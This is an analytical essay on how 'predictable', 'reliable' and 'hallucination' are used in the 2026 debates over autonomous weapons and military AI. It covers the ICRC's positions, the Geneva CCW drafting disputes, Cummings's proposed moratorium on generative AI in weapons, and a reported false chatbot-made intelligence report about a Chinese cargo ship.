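Arthur Holland Michel separates several of these meanings in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). He treats predictability as the extent to which someone can say what a system will do, and understandability as the extent to which they can say why. He also distinguishes between predicting a system's technical performance, its individual actions and the effects of its use.

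A system is technically predictable when its performance is consistent with its performance in earlier tests or use. The Dutch infrared detector did far worse on images taken from a lower altitude, so it was technically unpredictable to anyone who knew only its results on familiar images.

Operational predictability concerns what a system will do on a particular mission, such as which vehicle it will attack and when. Even with a perfect detector, an operator who sends the system to search a valley cannot predict this, because the operator does not know who will drive through. The predictability of effects concerns the consequences of the system's actions, such as whether a burning propane tank will kill people nearby.

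A landmine is highly predictable in the technical sense, since it explodes when enough weight presses on it. But the soldier who lays it cannot tell who will step on it in ten years. A timer that disables the mine after a month would help with that, but a more reliable trigger would not. Similarly, a manufacturer that raises its detector's score from 95% to 99% improves technical predictability, but may do little to address concerns about where the weapon will be and who else will be there.

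### The Red Cross and campaign positions

Since 2021 the ICRC has called on states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it defines as those designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. The definition covers use as well as design, so the same drone could be acceptable over open sea and forbidden over a town. Because it refers to effects, it does not require people to predict every turn a drone will make.

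The organisation argues from existing law, which forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit to military objectives. An attacker who cannot foresee a weapon's effects can neither limit them nor weigh them against the military advantage. A new prohibition would state this explicitly for autonomous weapons.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) asked states for two further rules, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations, because the law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

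The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. A weapon sent after the bus might strike it after it has regained its protection. A tank is much less likely to change status, so the person who launches the weapon has less to foresee. The restriction would make the weapon's effects more predictable without any change to its model.

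Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that people cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch, which helped to found the coalition, has also long argued for meaningful human control. For these campaigners, predictability is one of several conditions for control. Even a drone that never mistook anyone for an enemy soldier would fall under the coalition's proposed ban on targeting people, so better test results cannot settle the disagreement over that ban. They could weaken the part of the ICRC's case that rests on the risk of striking protected people, but would not affect its concern about who else might obtain such weapons.

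### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Developers of generative models joined the debate in early 2026, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to relax its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). He added that the oversight needed to protect civilians and soldiers did not exist at the time.

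The US government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A few hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to wording that Varella cites but calls alleged, the military will not use OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Varella coordinates a disarmament programme that campaigns for a treaty, and her account does not include a Pentagon response to the claim about reliability.

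Amodei's statement is about today's most capable general models, so it is not evidence about the small detectors on drones, which do a narrower job and which engineers can test against labelled images. He did not give an error rate or specify a task and conditions, so nobody could check when a model had become reliable enough. His objection applies only until models are reliable enough, unlike the coalition's objection to machines that target people. It is closer to Cummings's case for keeping generative AI out of weapon control, which is also based on the technology's errors.

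The OpenAI clause leaves the limit to law and Pentagon policy, and does not mention reliability. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not obviously the same as human control. Varella reports that US delegates in Geneva also rejected the phrase "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. If no law or policy requires human control of a given weapon, the clause as quoted forbids nothing. The main difference between the two companies' terms is therefore that Anthropic kept the judgement for itself, while OpenAI accepted the government's rules.

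### How "predictable" entered the Geneva drafts

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drew up "elements of an instrument", a phrase that left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

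The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) prohibits the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances of their use. It does not use the words "predictable" or "reliable". Under the draft, states should make sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. The draft mentions "unintended engagements" only in the part on accountability, as a risk that states should reduce through clear displays, instructions and training.

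By July 2026 the draft had added what the ICRC's paper describes as a duty to ensure that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets are "adequately predictable and reliable". The same paragraph dealt with traceability and explainability. In Holland Michel's terms, the older prohibition is about the predictability of effects, while the new duty applies to the machine itself and includes technical predictability. The ICRC supported both the prohibition and the duty, and argued that together they put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

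States disputed the new paragraph in the group's final week. The main public record is a set of unofficial, machine-made transcripts, and the one for 2 September, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), covers much of the dispute. The version under discussion no longer included the word "adequately". Australia, Singapore and Japan supported a qualifier of this kind, and Britain proposed "sufficiently". Singapore pointed out that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard the paragraph required.

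If "predictable" is left unqualified, a strict reading could exclude every learned system, because all of them make some errors that nobody foresaw. Adding a qualifier means somebody has to decide how much predictability is adequate, and none of the delegates who asked for the word proposed a figure. Australia said a system must be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep the weapon's functioning and effects lawful. This ties the standard to a purpose, but two armed forces could still apply it very differently.

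Britain's delegate said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, although engineers use them widely. Some diplomats might take "traceable" to mean that investigators can trace an attack to a responsible person. In technical usage, she said, it means that someone can reconstruct the data and decision logic behind a system's output.

A delegate from Utrecht University, who also spoke for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, thought the argument partly unnecessary. The law of war does not separately require predictability, but commanders cannot take precautions or judge proportionality unless they can foresee what an attack will do. The prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate already covers this idea, so the idea would remain even if the group deleted the disputed paragraph. This reasoning is convincing for a weapon's effects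 but less so for reliability, which the delegate found only in scattered references in the paragraphs on testing, stable performance and biased data.

Ukraine, whose forces use such technology every day, supported the terms "predictable" and "reliable" as common sense. Its delegate said that any responsible user of a weapon, and anyone in the chain of command, must want it to be both.

On 3 September the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revision that dropped "explainable" but kept the other three terms. According to that morning's United Nations transcript, he had also changed a duty to ensure that people understand these weapons into a duty to ensure that people can understand them, reasoning that actual understanding is difficult to guarantee. Chile, Stop Killer Robots and a delegate from Nottingham University objected to removing "explainable". The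 Nottingham delegate also asked what "adequately reliable" meant.

According to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, the same delegate proposed defining reliability as the probability that a weapon functions correctly, and predictability as the ability to reliably anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance "under foreseeable conditions of use". These definitions are much clearer than anything else in the debate, but the second covers only foreseeable conditions, such as a harvester in a wheat field in August. A new kind of decoy may not be foreseeable, so a weapon could count as predictable even if nobody knew how it would respond to one.

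Delegates also disagreed about testing. Earlier drafts called for tests in "variable" environments, and Utrecht's delegate warned that without this word a state could test in a narrow range of places and still comply. Mexico wanted trials that reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Britain replied that simulations might be unnecessary where a state can establish a weapon's performance by other means. For a learned detector, the choice of test environment may matter more than the choice between the words "predictable" and "reliable".

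### Objections from Russia, the United States and Türkiye

Russia wanted to replace "it is prohibited" with "must not be used". Its delegate called this a matter of style that would not change the meaning. Norway's delegate agreed that the two versions mean more or less the same thing but wanted to keep "prohibited", because many states favour a two-tier agreement that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. Switzerland and Panama pointed out that the convention uses the language of prohibition.

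In its other, more far-reaching proposal, Russia asked the group to add a passage from 2019 under which designers, testers and users must consider the risk of civilian casualties and ways to reduce it. They should also consider other risks "as appropriate", including unintended engagements, loss of control and acquisition by terrorists. The passage has two advantages: every state in the group had already agreed to it, and it applies from the design stage onwards, whereas the prohibition covers only use. But a state can consider a risk thoroughly and then accept it, so the passage would rarely stop anyone from using a weapon.

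Russia's delegate told a preparatory committee the following week that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that he saw no convincing case for new prohibitions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He added that such weapons could significantly reduce harm. If a learned munition killed fewer civilians than the artillery it replaced, more civilians would die under a rule that kept it out of use because nobody could explain its errors. To make that case, an armed force would have to measure both weapons in conditions like those of the war it is fighting, and the Russian delegate cited no such comparison.

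The US delegation presented its concerns as questions of legal accuracy, and wanted the text to state existing legal principles correctly and distinguish them from anything else. It argued that the prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate overlapped with neighbouring paragraphs, and that other delegations should explain what was wrong with the language states had agreed earlier. It also rejected a paragraph that called for a new legal review after significant changes to a weapon, and Russia wanted to delete the same paragraph as redundant. That paragraph matters especially for learned systems, because engineers may retrain them after the first review.

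The US objection has some merit, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks, and the December draft ties its own prohibition to what that law requires. Critics answer that the text was always meant to do more than repeat the law. Varella reports that in March the ICRC wanted it to clarify how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and to add specific measures. Pakistan argued that the group should ask whether a safeguard meets present challenges, rather than whether its wording already appears in the law of war.

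Türkiye was mainly concerned that the draft's wording on weapons reviews would indirectly bind it to obligations from Additional Protocol I, which it has not joined. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate said in a formal statement on 4 September that each "must" in the text reflects only the obligations a state already has. Türkiye also understood the text to mean that human control does not require constant direct control and that no state has to share source code or training data. Other states would find it hard to judge a learned weapon's predictability without access to either its data or its test results.

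The Turkish delegate counted paragraphs 31 and 32 among those worded with "must". The day before, the paragraphs around those numbers had begun with "it is prohibited", so the group had probably moved towards Russia's wording by the time the delegate spoke. Russia described the change as stylistic, but it made it easier for Türkiye to treat the prohibitions as a restatement of existing duties.

*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that same day that agreement was in doubt. The group nevertheless adopted its final report by consensus. The chair told the preparatory committee that the elements include prohibitions based on the law of war, control and human judgement, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. He said these measures rest on a requirement that people be able to understand the weapons' use and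 anticipated effects. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute.

### A ban, a risk or a condition of use

Some of these disputes are only about wording. As Utrecht's delegate noted, "anticipate the effects" and "predict the effects" mean the same thing, so a state that accepts the first has little reason to refuse the second. Other terms lead to different verdicts on the same strike, as the following comparison shows for the case of the drone and the harvester.

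| Description | Compared with | Does it fit the strike on the harvester? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (US directive) | What the makers intended or designed | Yes, if they meant the drone to tell harvesters from tanks |
| Unintended engagement (US directive) | What the commander or operator meant to attack | Yes |
| Unreliable (Britain, NATO) | The rate of correct results in a stated use | One strike cannot show this |
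| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit (December draft) | What users could foresee and confine in the circumstances | It depends on what they knew of the detector and the farmland |
| Outside meaningful human control (Stop Killer Robots) | What people understood and decided | It depends on the limits they set and whether they could intervene |

The ICRC's phrase "unpredictable autonomous weapons" suggests that unpredictability is a property of the weapon itself. That might be true of a few designs, such as a munition that rewrites its own target list in flight. For most learned systems, the measurements suggest that unpredictability depends on how and where the weapon is used, since the same detector can do well in one setting and badly in another. Anyone who wants to ban such a system as unpredictable therefore has to specify where it would be used and for what. The ICRC's full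 definition and the December draft both do this, through the words "or used" and "in the circumstances of their use", so they are closer to a condition on use than the short phrase suggests.

The US directive and the Russian proposal treat unintended engagements as a risk to reduce. Armed forces treat every other weapon this way, and the approach does not require software to be perfect, which nobody requires of gunners. But an estimate of risk is itself a prediction of how the weapon will behave. A commander who knows that one in 50 detections on farmland is false can weigh that figure against the value of the target. That commander has no such figure for a city where nobody has tested the detector.

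Limits on area, time and targets can avoid this problem, and no major participant rejects them in principle. They work well if people know the conditions in which a system stops being dependable, but Wood and Rebera observed that users may not know this. Limits that don't require this knowledge, such as the ICRC's restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, are more robust but reduce military advantage more.

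States still disagree on three substantive questions: whether machines may select people as targets at all, whether existing law is enough, and who decides when a weapon is predictable enough (the armed force that uses it, the company that made it, or states acting together).

### The November 2026 mandate

The group's report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that, according to the ICRC, called for the negotiation of an instrument.

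The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Anews reports that states instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, adds that most countries supported a binding agreement while the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

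Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said it failed to set out the steps needed to adopt new rules while the technology advances. The ICRC said it regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

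The conference's president expects the coming talks to clarify which weapons the law of war allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. The experts will therefore have to return to the standard of predictability that the September debate left undefined. If they recommend a binding protocol, that standard could become a treaty obligation for the states that join. Otherwise, each armed force may keep deciding for itself how predictable its weapons need to be.

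## What "hallucination" means and where the word fits

AI researchers call a chatbot's answer a hallucination when it is false and has no basis in any document the chatbot had to work from. Since armed forces began giving chatbots to their staff, officials and journalists have used the word for military mistakes too. Some engineers also use it when camera software detects objects that aren't there.

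### Fabricated text

In its usual technical sense, a hallucination is fabricated output from a generative model, stated as fact. A language model extends a text with words that are probable given its training and the text so far. Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot what is in container 14 on a ship whose manifest lists only 13. In the training text, a question about a container's contents usually comes before a description of cargo, and seldom before a statement that the container does not exist. The model may therefore answer "machine parts". It produces this answer by the same kind of calculation as a true one, and the sentence reads just as smoothly. Developers train models further to reply that a document lacks the answer when it does. This often works, but a model learns that reply from examples too, and may not produce it for an unusual document.

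In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without an outside cause, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. A language model perceives nothing when it answers a question about a manifest, so some researchers prefer "confabulation". Doctors use that word when some patients with brain damage fill gaps in their memory with false memories, without meaning to deceive anyone. This is a closer comparison because the chatbot's answer, "machine parts", also fills a gap with something plausible.

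Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, defines a hallucination as a response that is "fabricated in whole or in part" and gives "confabulation" as another name for it. Near the end of her paper she also calls hallucinations "predictive errors", a much broader term that includes a forecast of rain on a dry day and every launcher a system misses. If all of these count as hallucinations, the word means little more than "mistake".

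### Why published rates differ

Cummings acknowledges that researchers have no agreed way to define or measure hallucinations. They disagree, for example, about what to compare the output with. Suppose a manifest lists "pumps" and a chatbot summarises this as "pumps for a waterworks". If the pumps really are going to a waterworks, the summary is true, but the last three words are not in the document. They are a hallucination under a test of faithfulness to the source, but not under a test of factual accuracy. If the manifest is forged, a faithful summary passes the first test and fails the second. An intelligence analyst usually needs the faithful summary, because a lie on a manifest can be important evidence.

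Researchers also have to decide how to count refusals to answer. In an invented example, two chatbots each get 100 questions about ships.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct share of all questions | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 33% |
| Chatbot B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 9% |

Chatbot A is more accurate over all the questions, but an analyst who can look things up elsewhere is much safer with chatbot B.

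The distinction matters for a criticism from the AI Now Institute, a US research group. Commenting on Anthropic's and OpenAI's negotiations with the Pentagon, it argues that the debate has focused too much on human oversight and companies' "red lines", and too little on whether the technology works. It describes generative AI as fabricating outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy". Chatbot B is exactly 50% accurate but seldom fabricates anything, so without a named model and task, the figure is weak evidence about fabrication. The institute's point about the debate is stronger, because requiring a person to approve each target does little good if that person is reading an invented report.

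The length of the output changes the rate as well. If each sentence of a report has a 3% chance of containing an invention, independently of the others, the chance that a 20-sentence report contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46.$$

A developer could honestly publish either 3% or 46% for the same model.

The hallucination rates that Cummings cites come from different tasks and outdated models. They include 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing, 58% for ChatGPT 4 in legal analysis, and between 33% and 79% for the models that were OpenAI's latest when she wrote in 2025. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and OpenAI has since replaced both it and those later models. These rates are not a sound basis for estimating how often a chatbot on a military network fabricates something in 2026. A current estimate would require testing that chatbot on the kinds of documents and questions its users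 give it.

Even a low rate of hallucination would produce many errors at the present scale of use. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million US defence personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If one answer in a thousand contained a fabrication, 20 million prompts would produce 20,000 such answers. Most would probably be harmless, such as a wrong date in a memo, but a few might be about targets.

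### The argument for a moratorium

Cummings wants governments and other organisations to prohibit the use of generative AI to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon, whether on board or remotely. The ban would last until hallucinations can be "successfully modeled and predicted".

Cummings starts with the kinds of reasoning a weapon needs. A drone needs basic skill to stay level and rules to follow a flight plan. When no rule fits, it needs knowledge, and the hardest decisions need expertise. In 2023, for example, a Russian jet dumped fuel on a US MQ-9 drone and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, and its remote crew could not intervene in time because of the delay in the radio link. Some developers hope a generative model could supply the missing judgement. Cummings replies that such models cannot reason reliably under uncertainty, and that hallucinations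 add to the uncertainty.

Much of her evidence on reasoning is out of date. She reports that GPT-4 planned successfully in only about 12% of attempts without substantial human help, and cites a 10.3% success rate in a route-planning test. Models have since become far better at mathematics and at planning long programming tasks, so these results no longer support a general claim that generative AI cannot plan. The results were also never direct evidence about weapons. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer before anyone relies on it, but a drone crew has no such check on a model's guess about what a fighter pilot intends.

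Cummings's demand for predictability doesn't depend on any particular error rate. A commander can plan around a munition that fails only at dusk, but not around one that fails equally often in no known pattern, even if better models cut both error rates tenfold. She considers it impossible to eliminate hallucinations, but wants to know which circumstances make them more likely. She suggests that if shadows in tunnels caused a driverless car's false detections, brighter headlights might help.

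She does not say how good the predictions must be, and so leaves open the question that delegates in Geneva could not settle when they discussed "adequately" predictable weapons. One existing method shows why the answer matters. Semantic entropy, which she lists among the ways to detect hallucinations, involves putting the same question to a model several times with the random draw switched on. Software groups the answers that have the same meaning and calculates their spread,

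$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If ten answers about a cargo consist of five for "pumps", three for "centrifuge parts" and two for "furniture", $H$ is about 1.03, which warns the analyst that the model may be guessing. If all ten are "centrifuge parts", $H$ is zero, even if the ship is carrying pumps. The method therefore catches guesses that vary from run to run but misses an error that the model repeats.

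Cummings also rejects human supervision as a remedy. She argues that a lot of false information under time pressure overloads operators and can lead to automation bias. A lower error rate would reduce the overload, but it could also make operators more trusting, so that they catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

Her argument about development time is weaker, because the length of development does not show what engineers tested, and some old weapons had poor trials too. She says military drones went through 30 years of development before the Predator's first deployment in 1995, while generative AI reached the market after six years and without any military development. She counts those six years from a 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing images. Modern language models descend from the transformer, a network design from 2017, so the gap before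 GPT-3's commercial release in 2020 was even shorter than she says.

### Phantom braking and false detections

Cummings extends the word "hallucination" to computer vision. In the crash reports that US regulators require from operators of driverless cars, missed detections account for about 10% of crashes. In March 2023, for instance, a car from the company Cruise drove into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Its sensors had picked up the bus, but the software filtered out the rear half. False detections, which she also calls hallucinations, have caused about twice as many crashes as missed ones, although she notes that the exact number is unknown. Typically, the car brakes hard for an object that is not there, which engineers call phantom braking, and the vehicle behind runs into it.

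The two-to-one ratio compares crashes, and the ratio of the underlying errors could be very different. In an invented case, 1,000 false detections lead to 20 crashes, because most happen with nobody close behind, and 20 missed detections lead to 10. False detections cause twice as many crashes as missed detections but are 50 times as common. Designers also influence the ratio by choosing how much evidence the system needs before it acts. They may set this threshold low for a car, because an unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous than hitting a pedestrian. For a munition, acting on weak evidence means attacking, so its designers would have reason to set the threshold higher. The two-to-one ratio therefore cannot be applied to weapons.

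The crash data are better evidence that testing can miss common failures. Phantom braking became apparent only once companies had collected data on the road. If engineers can overlook a common failure in a car they drive through the same city every day, they can also overlook one in a weapon they test on a few ranges.

This evidence also does not match the scope of the proposed moratorium. The crashes involve learned vision, and Cummings herself says that driverless cars do not contain generative AI, "at least for now". If a false detection is a hallucination in the sense that justifies the moratorium, the moratorium should also cover ordinary recognition models in drones. Yet she credits computer vision and reinforcement learning with making drones highly reliable at tasks that need only skill and rules, and she limits her recommendation to generative AI. That narrower position is easier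 to defend if the crash data serve as an analogy, showing how learned systems can fail in ways that testing missed.

*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), makes the same comparison with cars. It calls generative and agentic AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons, but recommends strict governance and testing for AI-enabled weapons in general "rather than outright bans".

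### The objection from experience

Cummings quotes Elbaum and Panter, who argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that AI should work "without excessive human intervention when the shooting starts". In her own account of the opposing view, she concentrates on a more practical objection, that limits on a technology slow innovation and that engineers discover many failures only through real use. She largely accepts the second point and thinks simulation alone probably cannot make a generative system ready for deployment. A moratorium could therefore prevent the experience that would allow governments to lift it.

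She proposes a national research programme on hallucinations and a new science of testing, which would include physical ranges where systems meet rare situations under controlled conditions. Ranges would help test how systems handle smoke, terrain and unusual vehicles, but they would reproduce less well an enemy who studies the system and adapts. Driverless cars gained their experience on public streets because some US states accepted the risk to other road users, and she rules out a similar approach for weapons.

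A defender of generative AI could also point out that soldiers misjudge situations without warning, and that armed forces employ them anyway. In reply, a supporter of the moratorium would have to show that a model's unforeseen errors are worse than a person's or harder to contain. One reason to think so is that identical copies of a model share its errors. However, Cummings does not compare error rates for people and models in combat.

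A chatbot that helps to write an intelligence report is a difficult case for her proposal. She considers generative AI unready for weapon systems, even as an "assistive tool". The chatbot is not part of any weapon, but the report can lead to armed people being sent towards a target.

### The Chinese cargo ship

The best-known military case of this kind became public on 18 September 2026. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

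The error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly identified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

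The military prepared to intercept the ship. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, four people told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence. The officials found that a chatbot had helped produce the report and had misidentified the cargo, and the operation did not go ahead. One source said the report "almost started a war", and another called it "entirely false".

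Business Today's retelling adds that commanders "authorised an interception" and that the analyst used a second AI tool. Accounts closer to CNN's describe preparations to board without mentioning an order, and leave open whether the analyst used the same chatbot twice.

No official account confirms any of this. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's request for comment. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* adds that Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. The many other articles about the case repeat the claims of CNN's anonymous sources, so they do not independently confirm them.

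CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. A former official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". TechRadar notes that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through or whether the analyst knew about the error.

Without knowing the cargo, one cannot tell whether the chatbot hallucinated in the strict sense. It may have invented an item that appeared in none of its sources. It may have drawn a bad inference from a true record, for example by taking industrial pumps for equipment to enrich uranium. Or it may have faithfully summarised an intercepted message that was itself misleading. Business Today adopts the first version, writing that the system "invented" a detail. The descriptions closest to CNN's use "misidentified", which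 fits the second version at least as well. The summary of the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) states that the analyst, rather than the chatbot, mistakenly identified the material.

The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first because, although it apparently added no evidence, it made a chatbot's reply look like any other intelligence report. Officers know to be careful with a chatbot's reply, but a standard report suggests that an analyst has already checked the claim against its sources. The check that stopped the operation meant going back to those sources, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that any rule required this before the aircraft took off. The Indian Express reports that US agencies have no common guidelines for using such tools and that analysts feel pressure to produce reports faster. One of CNN's sources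 also knew of similar "hallucinations" elsewhere in the intelligence community.

*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-owned Global Times, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who also sees a risk when speed takes precedence over verification. This is an analyst's opinion, not a response from the Chinese government.

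### Keeping or replacing the word

The main advantage of "hallucination" is that most people already understand it. An officer who hears that a chatbot hallucinates knows that it may write a detailed, confident paragraph about something that does not exist. "Inaccuracy" would not convey this, because people expect an inaccurate report to get a number wrong, not to invent a shipment. "Confabulation" is more precise, but many readers would have to look it up, which makes it a poor choice for a warning.

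However, the word implies a mind that normally sees the world correctly and has briefly lost touch with it. A patient who hallucinates may recover by the next day, but a language model has no healthy state to return to, because it produces true and false sentences in the same way. The error may reappear whenever someone asks a similar question. AI Now similarly calls hallucinations an "inherent property" of these models. It attributes this to their probabilistic nature, which is only part of the explanation, because a model can still fabricate when its random sampling is turned off.

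The more practical problem is that the word covers errors that need different remedies. If a chatbot invents a container, an analyst can catch the error by tracing each claim to a line in the manifest. That check wouldn't work for a camera that labels a harvester as a tank, because there is no document to consult. Engineers would need more images of harvesters, a different threshold or a second sensor. If an inquiry records both errors as "AI hallucination", the people responsible for either system learn little about how to fix it.

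Some serious failures involve no fabrication. During the war with Iran, a US missile strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 150 civilians, according to Business Today. Citing Bloomberg, Business Today reports that an analyst had noted years earlier that the former naval facility was now a school. The note was in software that was not connected to the main target database, so planners kept using outdated information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* quotes a former official, Shanahan, who said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Even a perfectly accurate model could have proposed the school as a target if the database still listed it as a naval site.

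The table below gives the most precise term for each kind of failure and the evidence an investigator would need to confirm it. Several terms can apply to one event, because a model's error may be followed by a failure to check it and then by a wrongful strike.

| What happened | Most exact term | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot reports a container that is in none of its sources | Hallucination (fabrication) | The sources and the full answer |
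| A chatbot takes a real entry for pumps to mean centrifuge parts | Misidentification | The manifest and the actual cargo |
| A summary leaves out a line saying that a building is a school | Omission | The original document |
| A detector reports a launcher on an empty road | False detection | The image and a record of what was there |
| A detector labels a harvester as a tank | False detection, specifically a misclassification | The image and the detector's list of classes |
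| A detector reports nothing although an ambulance is in view | Missed detection | The image and the threshold in use |
| A database lists a school as a naval site | Outdated data | The date and origin of the entry |
| An officer approves a false proposal because the software made it | Automation bias | The time spent and the checks made |
| A munition hits a bus that nobody intended to attack | Unintended engagement | The commander's orders and the strike record |

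## How the choice of word affects who is held responsible

When a strike goes wrong, an armed force often has to describe it before anyone has finished investigating. The description can suggest that the software, the maker, the crew, their commander or nobody is at fault, but someone else may be responsible under the rules a court would apply.

In an invented case, an army uses an autonomous munition to find and destroy tanks in a farming valley. Its false-detection rate in trials was 2%, meaning that two of every 100 objects it identified as tanks were something else. An operator launches it on a commander's orders, and it destroys a combine harvester and kills the farmer driving it. The army's spokesperson could describe this in five ways.

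| Description | What the spokesperson might write | Where it directs blame |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "The AI saw a tank that wasn't there." | The model |
| Malfunction | "The munition malfunctioned." | The maker |
| Misidentification | "Our crew mistook a harvester for a tank." | The operator |
| Unintended engagement | "We never meant to attack this vehicle." | The commander, whose orders show what the army meant to attack |
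| Unpredictable behaviour | "Nobody could have known it would do this." | Nobody, or the state that fielded the weapon |

"Hallucination" is the least accurate of the five, since the munition has no generative model and there really was a vehicle in the field. The word also puts the blame on a weapon, which no court can try. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, notes that both sides of the debate generally accept that a weapon is not a moral agent and cannot have the state of mind that a war crime requires. Wood and Rebera object even to saying that machines "decide" or "choose", and prefer "execute processes". A sentence about what the AI saw leaves out the people who picked the training images, set the threshold and launched the munition.

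Calling the strike on the harvester a "malfunction" implies that the weapon departed from its design, but the maker would reply that the strike fell within the tested 2%. The word would fit better if a memory chip had failed in flight. The word also protects the people who launched the weapon. Heller treats it as a non-criminal accident when a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, as long as the soldier who fired the missile did not suspect it might.

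"Misidentification" suggests that a person looked at the harvester and mistook it for something else, when no person had looked at it. The word would suit a decision-support system, where an officer approves each target, although it may be unfair to an officer who had only seconds to decide. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told the US Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites research on aviation accidents that found a similar mismatch, with investigators and courts still holding pilots responsible as automated systems took over more of the flying.

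The US military's term "unintended engagement" is accurate if the orders were to attack tanks and the weapon hit a harvester, but it leaves open whether the commander should have expected harvesters in the valley in August.

### State responsibility and precautions

The choice of word makes little legal difference for the state. The rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission compiled in 2001 treat the conduct of a state's armed forces as the conduct of the state, even when soldiers exceed their orders. They contain no general requirement of intent. The state therefore cannot disown a strike by its forces as the act of an algorithm or a supplier.

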